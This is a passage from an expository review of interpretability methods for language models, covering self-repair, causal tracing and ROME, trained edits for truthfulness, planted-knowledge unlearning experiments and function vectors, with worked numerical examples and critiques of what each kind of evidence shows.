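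In October 2026 Ahmad and colleagues argued that it mostly does have one. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found that one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they changed the signal gradually, from a dose of +1 to −1 and beyond, and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict. Between +1 and −1, most of the units followed a straight line:

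contribution = own + γ · dose

γ is fixed for each unit, and "own" is fixed for each type of statement. If γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight that opposes the main signal even in the undamaged model, though less as the signal weakens. Of the 81 units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at doses in between fairly well (R² from 0.65 to 0.91), whereas a backup that switched on only once the damage was severe would stay flat and then jump. In the "Mary and John" task, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation examined.

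This is a better explanation than backup parts that activate only after a failure, because earlier studies measured the model only before and after a deletion, which cannot show whether a part switches on or responds gradually. The backup head's rise from 0.07 to 0.21 fits either account. Still, the evidence comes from two tasks, the researchers chose the 81 units for their connection to words about truth, and the response stops being linear when they push the signal past full reversal.

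*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (November 2026) suggests that several processes are at work together. It removed ten retrieval heads from the small model Pythia-410M, one at a time. The backup heads' response grew, while the suppression of the predicted word fell almost to zero by the tenth head, leaving little to release. Blocking only the direct path from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not produce the backup response, so the backup heads must react to changes that reach them by other routes.

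Self-repair can make a shared part look specialised, as well as hide a part's importance. Suppose a head serves both mathematics and translation, and later layers can compensate for its loss in translation but not in mathematics. Removing the head would lower only the mathematics score, even when compared with removing random heads from the same layer. To rule this out, a researcher would have to hold the later layers at their normal values while removing the head and check whether translation then suffers too.

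## Editing a chosen location to produce the behaviour

Instead of removing a part of a model and looking for damage, a researcher can change the part's activity and see whether a behaviour appears. If an edit to a few attention heads makes a model more truthful, it is tempting to conclude that those heads carry truthfulness. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, set out the reasoning behind many such studies:

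1. Use a rule of thumb to find a candidate location.
2. Run the model on a set of inputs and record the activations there.
3. Edit those activations and let the model produce new outputs.
4. If the outputs change in the expected way, count this as evidence that the location is responsible for the behaviour.

A successful edit shows that changing the chosen location is enough to change the behaviour. The behaviour may have depended on something else before the edit, and editing a different location might have worked equally well. Researchers first encountered this problem when they tried to find where models store facts.

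### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

In 2022 Meng, Bau and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that compares three runs of the same prompt:

- In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record all its activations.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model will probably get the answer wrong.
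- In the restored run, they add the same noise but reset one activation to its value from the clean run.

The importance of the restored activation, which they call its indirect effect, is

P("Seattle" with noise and one activation restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

Meng and colleagues ran this on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name.

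They then tested this by editing the weights. Their method, ROME, treats one matrix W in an MLP layer as a memory. The matrix receives a vector k that identifies the subject (the key) and returns a vector Wk that holds what the layer contributes about that subject (the value). To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first searches for a value v* that leads the model to answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing what the model takes the Space Needle to be. It then changes the matrix to

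W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

where k* is the key for the Space Needle. C records how keys tend to overlap in ordinary text, and it helps to limit the damage to other memories. This is a rank-one edit, meaning that the change to the matrix is the product of just two vectors.

Suppose keys have two entries and C can be ignored. Before the edit, the layer returns (3, 1) for the Space Needle's key (1, 0) and (2, 5) for another subject's key (0, 1). If v* is (0, 4), the formula makes the layer return (0, 4) for the Space Needle and still return (2, 5) for the other subject.

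On a test set of false facts, ROME made the false answer more probable than the true one in essentially all cases, and in 96.4% of cases when the researchers rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits at the last token of the subject's name carried over best to rephrased prompts when made at layer 18, within the range that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this match as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

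However, the algebra guarantees that W′k* = v* whatever W was. In the toy example, the edit would work just as well if the layer had held nothing about the Space Needle and returned (0, 0) for it. ROME also chooses v* to produce the new answer. A successful edit therefore shows that the layer can hold a fact in a form that later layers use, but not that it held the old fact. Meng and colleagues came close to this point when they conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well.

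### Tracing does not predict where to edit

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison fact by fact. If tracing finds one fact at layer 5 and another at layer 20, the first should be easier to rewrite at layer 5 and the second at layer 20.

They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. For each fact they measured the tracing effect at a layer and how well ROME could rewrite the fact there. Their rewrite score is the increase in the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest increase possible:

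(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in this model, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Across the nine layers tested, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer except the last, which leaves little variation among facts for tracing to explain. But this can't fully account for how little tracing explained, because Hase and colleagues also tested methods and goals with less uniform success. Averaged over four editing methods and five kinds of edit, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The result also held for a second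 model, a second dataset and a localisation method based on zeroing activations.

The researchers tested five kinds of edit to find one that tracing would predict. Four were not closely related to tracing: inserting a false answer, restoring the answer the model gives when its input is noisy, erasing a fact, and strengthening a fact. The fifth, "fact forcing", was more closely related. It trained the model to give the true answer even with noise added to the subject, as in causal tracing. With ordinary fine-tuning as the editing method, tracing explained about 3% of additional variance for fact forcing, compared with 1.5% in the other experiments. The relationship was statistically clear (p < 0.0001) but of little use. Even for fact forcing, always picking an early or middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

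Hase and colleagues summarise their explanation as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. Their result doesn't show that causal tracing is wrong, because tracing measures which activations carry information about the answer when the model processes a prompt, while editing measures which weights a researcher can change to get a new answer. If these are different properties, a successful edit cannot confirm a tracing result.

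Tracing scores and editing success do sometimes agree at the level of whole layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right. It reports a correlation of 0.98 between a layer's tracing score and its editing success in one such model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream. In Dream, edits kept working in layers where the tracing scores had already fallen. The correlation in LLaDA resembles the match between averages that Meng and colleagues found, and does not show whether tracing an individual fact would help anyone edit it.

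### Sixteen heads for truthfulness

Wang and Veitch tested a localisation claim that seemed to have better support. Li and colleagues had proposed inference-time intervention, a method that steers a few attention heads to make a model more truthful. They reported that editing 16 heads worked, and that editing every head made the answers no more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this with Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads across 32 layers.

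Their questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Each question has several true and several false answers. The researchers gave the model a question, one of its answers and then an unrelated second question, and recorded the output of every head at the last token. For each head, they trained a probe to predict from this output whether the answer was true. They chose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

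The intervention adds a fixed vector to the output of each chosen head at every token the model writes. Leaving out the MLP, the residual stream after a layer becomes

r′ = r + W(o + αθ)

Here r is the residual stream before the layer, o is the list of all 32 heads' outputs, and W is the matrix that carries those outputs into the residual stream. The vector θ equals σ_h·u_h at each chosen head h and zero at the other heads. The direction u_h runs from the head's average output after false answers to its average after true ones, and σ_h is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction. α sets the strength of the edit.

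A model could avoid saying anything false by refusing to answer, so other language models scored its answers for both truthfulness and informativeness. Wang and Veitch multiplied the two average scores. They repeated the experiment with 16 different sets of 16 random heads, computing a new steering vector for each head. Steering the heads chosen by probes worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

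This looks like good evidence. It includes a comparison with random parts of the same size, which many localisation studies lack, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

### The best possible edit

The random heads might have failed because the edits made to them were poor. Wang and Veitch argue that a fair comparison should use the best edit available at each location, and they used training to search for that edit.

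They arranged the TruthfulQA answers into pairs, with a true answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻ to the same question x. This gave them 6,560 training pairs from 60% of the questions. Then they used a method for training models on preferences, called IPO, which minimises

[ln( (π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) / (π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ) − 1/(2τ)]²

where π₀ is the original model's probability for an answer and π is the edited model's. The fraction inside the logarithm measures how far the edit has shifted the odds towards the true answer. The setting τ fixes the size of the shift to aim for. With τ = 0.5, the loss is zero when the odds have risen by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Raising the probability of the true answer by 65% and lowering that of the false one by the same factor would achieve this. With a limit on the shift, training has less reason to damage everything else the model does.

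To confine the edit to particular heads, they trained a rank-one change to the matrix W in such a form that the layer computes

r′ = r + W(o + (a·o)b)

This is the earlier steering formula with two changes. The direction b is now learned in training instead of computed from averages, and the strength of the edit, a·o, now depends on the heads' current activity. Because b is set to zero outside the chosen heads, the edit adds nothing to the other heads.

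For comparison, they first let the edit use every head in every layer. The edited model was nearly perfect at being both truthful and informative, and far better than anything inference-time intervention had achieved. This contradicts the earlier finding that using all the heads is no better than using 16. The trained edit did about as well when confined to the 16 heads chosen by probes, and often just as well when confined to the random heads from the first comparison.

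| | 16 heads chosen by probes | 16 random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with average differences | Clear improvement | Often no noticeable effect |
| Trained edit | About as good as editing all heads | Often just as good |

Sixteen heads may give an edit too much freedom, in which case success at a single head would be stronger evidence of localisation. Wang and Veitch picked 24 single heads at random and trained an edit at each. Five matched the edit that used all the heads, and none of the five had an especially accurate probe. If the sample is representative, around 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work as well, and the number is unlikely to be below about 90. That is too many for any one of them to be *the* location of truthfulness.

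The other 19 heads did not match the full edit, so location does make some difference. It would be useful to know how often the heads with the best probes succeed on their own. If nearly all of them did, compared with about one in five random heads, probe accuracy would be a good guide to where to edit, even though it doesn't identify a single location.

### Why the first comparison misled

The probe and the steering vector come from the same recorded activations. When a head's outputs after true answers are clearly separated from its outputs after false ones, the probe is accurate and the difference between the two averages is a reliable direction. At a head where the averages are almost equal, the direction between them is mostly noise. The formula still scales it by the standard deviation, so it pushes the head with ordinary strength in a more or less arbitrary direction.

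Choosing heads by probe accuracy therefore also selects the heads that will receive good steering vectors, so the first comparison varied the quality of the edit as well as its location. A random control has to match the chosen part in both size and quality of edit. The p-value does not rule out this problem, because it only shows that the difference between the two groups is real.

The probes also detect something slightly different from the behaviour in question. They are applied at the end of an unrelated question and detect whether an earlier answer was true, not whether the model is about to say something true.

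Later work raises further doubts about choosing heads by probe accuracy. *RealControlBench* (2026) used inference-time intervention to make models follow instructions. Hundreds of heads tied for the best probe score, but the method needed only 48, so the program's tie-breaking determined which ones it used. The probes' task was probably too easy, since many heads may pick up a superficial cue that gives away the right label. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tried a similar method on a dataset about social norms. In a Llama model, the best head's probe reached 78.5% validation accuracy, yet steering the selected heads gave no gain. The method did work in three other models, where it clearly outperformed steering the same heads by the same amount in the opposite direction.

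### What a trained edit can show

Wang and Veitch conclude that successful edits alone provide little or no evidence for localisation. They also suggest, as the narrowest reading of their results, that truthfulness "does not appear to be localizable". The first conclusion is well supported, but the second goes beyond what the experiment shows.

A trained edit can install a new behaviour. The 6,560 pairs contain a lot of information about what truthful answers to this kind of question look like, and training can write some of it into a and b. The edit can then work at any head from which it can influence later layers. Even if truthfulness in Alpaca-7B depended on 16 particular heads, a trained edit at another head could succeed by overriding those heads or supplying a signal they normally supply. The results would look the same as if truthfulness were spread across the whole network. The experiment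 therefore shows that such edits are too powerful to reveal where a behaviour was originally located, or whether it was localised at all.

The results call for caution because Wang and Veitch may not have fully confined the edit to the chosen heads. They restricted b, which determines what the edit adds, but they describe no such restriction on a, which determines how strongly it acts. The product a·o can therefore draw on all 32 heads in the layer. The strength of an edit at a random head could depend on a signal in one of the probe-selected heads in that layer. The edit would enter the residual stream at the random head, but part of the relevant information would come from elsewhere. Wang and Veitch mention that a constant strength could replace a·o, but they preferred the flexible version because it is closer to the best possible edit. Repeating the test with a constant strength, or restricting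 a to the same heads as b, would show how much this matters.

A single-head edit has 4,096 trained numbers in a and 128 in b. This is tiny compared with the model's 7 billion parameters, but it allows much more freedom than steering with average differences, where nothing is trained to produce the desired output. The training and test questions also come from the same benchmark, so an edit could do well by learning habits common to the benchmark's true answers, such as denying a popular belief, without making the model more truthful in general.

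A useful control would be to train the same kind of edit to produce an arbitrary behaviour that the model has no reason to represent. The similar control that Arora and colleagues ran for grammar, described earlier, removed their search method's lead. If random heads in Alpaca-7B could be trained equally well to answer by a meaningless rule, we would learn little about truthfulness from their success with it.

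Producing a behaviour by editing a location still does not show that the behaviour is localised there. If trained edits are too powerful to count as evidence against a location, they cannot count as evidence for it either. The same objection applies to ROME, since it searches for the value that produces the new answer.

### What survives of the claim

With trained edits, the chosen heads still gave slightly better multiple-choice scores than random heads, though the gap was narrower than with the original steering vectors. These scores compare the probabilities that the model gives to fixed answers. A model that gives a true answer a probability of 0.002 and a false one 0.001 passes the test, but when it writes freely it will almost always say something else.

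Wang and Veitch suggest that the chosen heads may be special for what the model "knows" and not for what it outputs, although they caution that this is not rigorous evidence. A more ordinary explanation is that the probes, which learned from fixed answers in the same benchmark, may have selected heads that are good at distinguishing that kind of text.

"Truthfulness is located in these 16 heads" can mean several things, and the experiments affect each of them differently:

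| Claim about the 16 heads | Status after the random-head test |
|---|---|
| A probe can read from them whether an answer was true | Unaffected |
| An edit there can make the model more truthful | True, but also true of many other heads |
| Steering them with average differences works better than steering random heads that way | Supported |
| They matter more than other heads for ranking fixed answers | Weakly supported |
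| The model needs them in order to be truthful | Not tested, since nobody removed them |
| Truthfulness can be controlled only from them | False |

The third claim has practical value. Someone who wants to make this model more truthful with little compute, and has no time to train an edit, can reasonably use probes to choose the heads. But it doesn't follow that truthfulness is located only in those heads.

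Wang and Veitch argue that a small set of heads cannot monitor truthfulness, because changes in completely unrelated places can alter the behaviour. This is a serious problem if the model is trained further, since its answers could then change without the usual change in the monitored heads. But a monitor for an unmodified model needs only a signal that reliably accompanies untruthful answers. Whether these heads give such a signal depends on how well the probes work on answers the model writes itself, which edits at other heads cannot show.

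### Planting knowledge in a known place

Nobody knows where truthfulness is in Alpaca-7B, or whether it has a particular location, so it is impossible to tell whether the probes found the wrong heads or whether finding the right ones would not have helped. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, separated these possibilities by putting knowledge in a location they chose and then trying to remove it.

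They used 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 90% of the questions. They then picked a random 10% of the value vectors in the MLP layers, which are the vectors that an MLP adds together to produce its output, and trained only these on the remaining questions, so that all the new knowledge entered the model through a known set of weights. Finally, they made the model unlearn this knowledge by changing either those weights or a random set of the same size elsewhere.

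Editing the correct weights did not clearly improve unlearning compared with editing random ones. Lee and colleagues scored how well each model forgot the target answers while keeping the others, on a scale where higher is better. With one standard unlearning method, Llama scored 0.619 when they edited the correct weights and 0.625 when they edited random ones. Across four methods, two models and two measures, no difference was close to statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). Five runs per condition may be too few to detect small differences, but the average scores were also very similar.

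This supports the main lesson of the truthfulness experiment in a case where the answer is known. Being able to change what a model says about a fact does not reveal where the fact entered its weights. But the knowledge got there in an unusual way, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not hold for models trained normally.

What counts as success also matters. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted personal details of invented people in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and stored each group's details by changing only that group's own 5% of the eligible weights, scattered at random through the network. They then used several unlearning methods to remove the details of three groups, and measured whether each method had mainly changed the weights assigned to those groups. Their precision score is the probability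 that a randomly chosen weight from the assigned set shows more sign of editing than one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance.

For email addresses in the smaller model, the most effective existing method, SimNPO, had a precision of only 0.515. Judged by the models' outputs, it still suppressed the addresses almost as well as an "oracle" method that was given the weights to change and had a precision of 0.915.

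The edited models began to differ when Boglioni and colleagues trained them briefly on other people's details and then asked each one again for the deleted addresses, up to 200 times per person. The oracle's model leaked the fewest addresses. Editing the right place may therefore affect whether knowledge is removed, even if it has little effect on whether the model stops expressing it.

This evidence is limited in two ways. For numerical details, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did. The oracle also used a different training objective from SimNPO, so the comparison differs in both objective and location. Running the oracle's objective on an equally large random set of weights would separate the two effects. Lee and colleagues included that kind of control but did not test whether the knowledge came back, and a single experiment could include both.

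Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, that the robustness of edits depends strongly on how researchers choose the components to edit. Durability may therefore be a better test of whether the location is right than immediate success, although an edit could also last because it blocks every route to the output.

### The place to train may not be the place in use

*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for teaching a model a task. The researchers used patching to find a task's circuit in Mistral-7B, then fine-tuned only the 800 weight matrices identified from that circuit. They compared this with fine-tuning 800 random matrices in the same proportions of attention and MLP. The goal was to train the model on arithmetic without lowering its accuracy on science questions. Both methods did better than fine-tuning all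 the weights, but fine-tuning the circuit was not substantially better than fine-tuning random matrices. Accuracy on arithmetic did not rise above its starting level, so the experiment mostly compares how well each method limited the loss of accuracy.

The circuit helped a little more when the aim was to remove knowledge about biology. The model got 73.6% of the targeted questions wrong after training on the circuit and 71.6% after training on random components, and training on the circuit also preserved slightly more of its other knowledge. When the aim was to unlearn a pattern-copying task that depends mainly on attention, the figures were 95.5% and 95.2%.

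Chen and colleagues attribute this to circuits changing during training. Attention components changed their roles much more than MLP layers did, so a circuit found beforehand soon became outdated, especially for tasks that rely on attention. To test this, they fine-tuned the whole model, found the circuit in the result, and then trained only those components in the original model. This time, accuracy was substantially better on both arithmetic and science questions. A larger circuit found in advance also outperformed a random choice of components, perhaps because it included more of those that would become important.

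The benefit of choosing a location may also depend on the model. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used the same corrections of AI agents' mistakes to train two versions of an edit, one confined to a located part of the model and one using all layers. The results across five model families followed no general rule.

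## Function vectors: task states that can be extracted and reused

A trained edit can install a behaviour in a place previously unrelated to it. Researchers can lower that risk without training by recording a state that the model produces while doing a task, then adding that state while the model processes a different prompt. The best-known states of this kind come from in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without changing its weights. For example, given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a capable model continues with "dirty", although the prompt never mentions opposites.

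In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the part of the model that carries the task "give the opposite" in such a prompt. They found they could extract a representation of this task from a few attention heads, and called it a function vector.

### Building the vector

To build a vector for opposites, researchers start with N prompts that the model answers correctly. They average each head's output at the last token:

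ā_j = (1/N) · [a_j(p₁) + a_j(p₂) + … + a_j(p_N)]

Here a_j(p) is what head j adds to the residual stream on prompt p. Next they scramble the examples so that these no longer show the relation, as in "hot → small, big → cold, clean →", and patch in one head's average. The head's causal indirect effect is the gain in the probability of the right answer:

P("dirty" with scrambled examples and a_j ← ā_j) − P("dirty" with scrambled examples)

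Averaging this over many prompts and many tasks gives the head's average indirect effect. The function vector v is the sum of ā_j over the heads with the highest scores, and researchers add it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt:

v = Σ ā_j, then h ← h + v

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "dirty" has a probability of 0.10 after the scrambled examples. Patching head 1 raises it to 0.30, patching head 2 raises it to 0.25, and patching head 3 leaves it at 0.10, so the effects are 0.20, 0.15 and 0. If other prompts and tasks give similar scores, the researchers keep heads 1 and 2. If the average outputs of these heads on opposites are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), their sum is v = (2, 1, 2). Adding v to the residual stream for the bare prompt "fast →" might change it from (1, 4, 0) to (3, 5, 2). If v encodes the task, the model now continues with "slow".

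Hendel and colleagues described the closely related task vector at about the same time. It is the whole residual stream at the last token in one layer, and it replaces the state in the new prompt instead of being added to it.

### The founding result

Todd and colleagues tested six simple tasks: opposites, capital letters, capital cities, English to French, past tenses and plurals. They built each vector from 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, and from 100 heads in the largest Llama 2 model, then added it about a third of the way through the layers.

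| Average accuracy on six tasks | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, scrambled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, scrambled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten good examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. Choosing the heads mattered, since GPT-J reached only 9.5% without examples when the researchers instead added the average of the entire residual stream.

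The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the opposite of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it. In suitable models, the effect is large enough to serve as a positive control for other transfer experiments.

### Why this is stronger evidence than ablation

Removing part of a model can lower its score for many reasons, including damage that has little to do with the task, but it is much harder to produce correct answers by accident. The same vector goes into every prompt, so it cannot contain the individual answers, and a prompt without examples gives the model no other way to learn which task to do. If the model then follows "fast" with "slow" and "dry" with "wet", the vector must have triggered a process that works out opposites.

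The later layers must compute each word's opposite, because adding a fixed vector v can't do this alone. If adding v turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", adding it twice would change nothing, so v would have to be zero. This fits Todd and colleagues' finding that a vector loses most of its effect when they add it late in the network.

A basic control also supports the choice of heads. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) built vectors from the lowest-scoring heads, and accuracy fell to or below its level without a vector.

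Transfer is also a more demanding test than a probe. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, trained probes to tell 14 tasks apart in three Gemma models. The probes succeeded at formatting tokens throughout the prompt. But when the researchers moved the state at each of these tokens into a prompt without examples, only the state from the token just before the answer reliably restored the task. A probe can therefore identify a task from states that do not reliably make the model perform it.

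Still, a function vector shows that a state is sufficient for a task, not that it is necessary, and the heads it comes from are not specific to one task. The ranking averages over all tasks, so the same ten heads in GPT-J are used for opposites, plurals and translation into French. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* likewise averages its scores over 37 tasks. Only the content of the heads' output is specific to opposites, and even that may include much other information.

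### The same relation in another format

Opiełka and colleagues tested how much of that content concerns the task. They used two Llama and two Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and seven relations, including opposites, synonyms, and cause and effect. They presented each relation in open-ended English prompts, open-ended French or Spanish prompts, and multiple-choice questions.

The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the larger Llama model, function vectors from prompts of the same question type had an average similarity of 0.90, regardless of the relation, while vectors for the same relation from different question types averaged almost 0.

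It would be easy to conclude that the model has unrelated representations of "opposite" for the two formats. A toy example shows why that doesn't follow. Let the first two entries of a vector stand for open-ended and multiple-choice format, and the last two for opposites and translation:

| Prompt | Vector |
|---|---|
| Opposites, open-ended | (3, 0, 1, 0) |
| Translation, open-ended | (3, 0, 0, 1) |
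| Opposites, multiple-choice | (0, 3, 1, 0) |

The first two vectors have a similarity of 9/10. The first and third have a similarity of 1/10, even though the part that stands for opposites is identical in both. In the real measurements, format dominates the vectors, but they could still share a smaller part for the relation. A better test would be to subtract the average vector for each format and compare the remainders.

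The effects on the model's output suggest that the relation does survive, at least across languages. Opiełka and colleagues gave the larger Llama model a prompt that mixed examples of opposites with examples of translation into French, ending in "salty". Without intervention, the model favoured the French for "salty". The opposites vector from English prompts favoured "sweet", while the one from French prompts raised the probability of "su" by 31 percentage points and "dou" by 27, both of which begin French words for "sweet".

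The multiple-choice vector produced an opening bracket, which is weaker evidence against a shared relation than it looks. The right output in a multiple-choice prompt is a letter, so there is no reason to expect a vector from those prompts to make "sweet" more likely.

The researchers then searched for heads whose output depends on the relation but not the format. For each head, they computed a table S of the similarities between its outputs for every pair of 1,050 prompts. A second table, D, has a 1 where two prompts share a relation and a 0 elsewhere. The head's score is the rank correlation between S and D, which is high if prompts about the same relation give similar outputs in every format. The researchers summed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to get what they call a concept vector.

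The heads that ranked highest on this score were almost entirely different from those that ranked highest on average indirect effect. In each of the four models, the two top fives had no head in common, and the two top twenties shared between zero and four. Concept vectors also had steadier effects across prompt types. In the "salty" prompt, they raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 percentage points when extracted from English, French and multiple-choice prompts respectively.

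However, concept vectors did little in prompts without examples. They could strengthen a relation that the prompt already showed, but not start the task. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept-vector heads might detect the relation while the function-vector heads carry it out, or that the concept-vector heads might form a backup that normally does nothing. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. Either way, the model contains format-independent information about opposites, and the heads that best represent it are not the ones that start the task.

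### Other wordings and plain instructions

A change of wording matters less than a change of answer format. Todd and colleagues added their vectors to prompts in 20 other layouts, with no examples, and got 40.0% accuracy, compared with 6.2% without the vectors. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested six models on 12 tasks, with eight wordings of each, using a simpler kind of vector, the average residual stream after examples minus the average without them. In one Llama model, vectors for opposites scored 73.8% on the wording they came from and 74.4% on the others. The largest loss was for English-to-Spanish translation, from 83.3% to 65.6%.

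However, these wordings all name the task, as in "The opposite of X is", so the receiving prompt already contains the instruction and the vector only has to improve the model's performance. Within each of the six models, the tasks that went better without a vector also tended to go better with one (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87). The result is good evidence that wording hardly matters, but weaker evidence that the vector contains everything the model needs to do the task.

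Nadaf's data also support the warning about similarity scores. After controlling for task, a vector's similarity to the vector from the receiving wording explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variance in accuracy.

A bigger change is to replace the examples with an instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city". Davidson and colleagues built function vectors from both kinds of prompt for about 50 datasets. In the best models, the vectors built from instructions raised accuracy on prompts without examples from below 20% to above 50%. The two kinds of prompt shared 7 of their 20 highest-scoring heads in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and 4 of 20 in one with 8 billion.

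Davidson and colleagues correctly describe the heads as mostly distinct, but the overlap is also far above chance, since two random sets of 20 heads from these models would share fewer than one on average. They also found that heads chosen with instructions were fairly good at supplying the state from examples, while heads chosen with examples were worse at supplying the state from instructions.

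Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone, possibly because they hold complementary information. In some models, however, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain comes from the stronger intervention.

Different heads do not necessarily mean different mechanisms, either. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) kept the instructions fixed and changed only how heads were scored. The usual method patches heads one by one. They instead traced the right answer's score backwards through the network and credited the heads that attended to the key words of the instruction. This selected mostly different heads, and vectors from these heads were up to 19 percentage points more accurate. Since changing the scoring method can change which heads are selected for a single kind of prompt, some of the difference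 that Davidson and colleagues found between two kinds may also reflect how the method ranks heads.

Pham and colleagues also put each head's average output back at that head's own location, instead of adding one sum at a single layer. This raised accuracy by up to 16 points. A single summed vector seems to be a simplified version of a state that the model normally spreads over several layers.

### Large differences between models

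The early studies used only a few models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested function vectors and task vectors on 11 tasks in up to 36 models from 14 families. They compared each result with the model's accuracy after five examples, and counted how many combinations of model and task recovered a given share of it:

| Share of five-example accuracy recovered | Over 50% | Over 75% | Over 90% | Over 100% |
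|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, original settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With the original settings, fewer than half of the combinations recovered at least half of the accuracy. The second row comes from a search over the layer, the number of heads and the strength of the vector. Its results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers kept the best of many results on only 50 test questions.

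The number of heads needed to build a function vector is the most direct evidence of how localised the task is. In one Mistral model with 1,024 heads, the vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the total, so this task state is hardly localised. Translation from English into other languages also tended to need 64 heads or more, whereas translation into English worked with few.

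Da Silva and colleagues found no feature of the models' design that explained the differences. A failed function vector is therefore only weak evidence that a model lacks a reusable task state, because the state may exist in a form that a sum of a few heads' outputs at one layer does not capture.

### What a single direction misses

One reason for such failures could be that a function vector moves thousands of numbers together in fixed proportions. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, instead adjusted a few neurons separately, where a neuron is one entry in an attention head's output. They began with the standard estimate of what happens to the right answer's logit when a neuron changes by δ:

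change in logit ≈ g · δ

The slope g is how fast the logit rises as the neuron's activation increases from its normal value. The estimate assumes that doubling δ doubles the effect, and that the effects of several neurons add up. Ernst and colleagues checked these assumptions on English-to-French translation in a small Llama model, using the 16 neurons estimated to help most. Some of them lowered the right answer's logit. Others raised it only up to a certain strength, and when the researchers changed two neurons in different layers together, the two had different best strengths.

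They then wrote a search procedure that repeatedly updates which neurons to change and by how much. On six tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt, changing 64 neurons gave the Llama model an average accuracy of 89%, compared with 57% for function vectors at the best layer for each task. Without the repeated updates, changing 64 neurons reached only 66%, so most of the advantage came from the updates, which treat each neuron individually and allow for interactions.

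This result shows that a single global direction leaves out a lot that matters for control. It is weaker evidence about where the model normally represents the task, because the search trains the changes to produce the right answers. Wang and Veitch found the same weakness in the trained edits for truthfulness. When Ernst and colleagues searched only one layer, a third of the way through the model, 64 neurons were again enough for effective control. With fewer neurons, spreading them over several layers worked clearly better.

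Some of the neurons were not specific to one concept, either. In a related experiment on steering longer texts, the researchers found a set of 256 neurons for each of 150 concepts in a Gemma model. The same 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the sets, so they probably help express almost any concept. The remaining neurons reflected meaning to some extent, since related concepts tended to have overlapping sets.

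### A task, a format or a set of answers?

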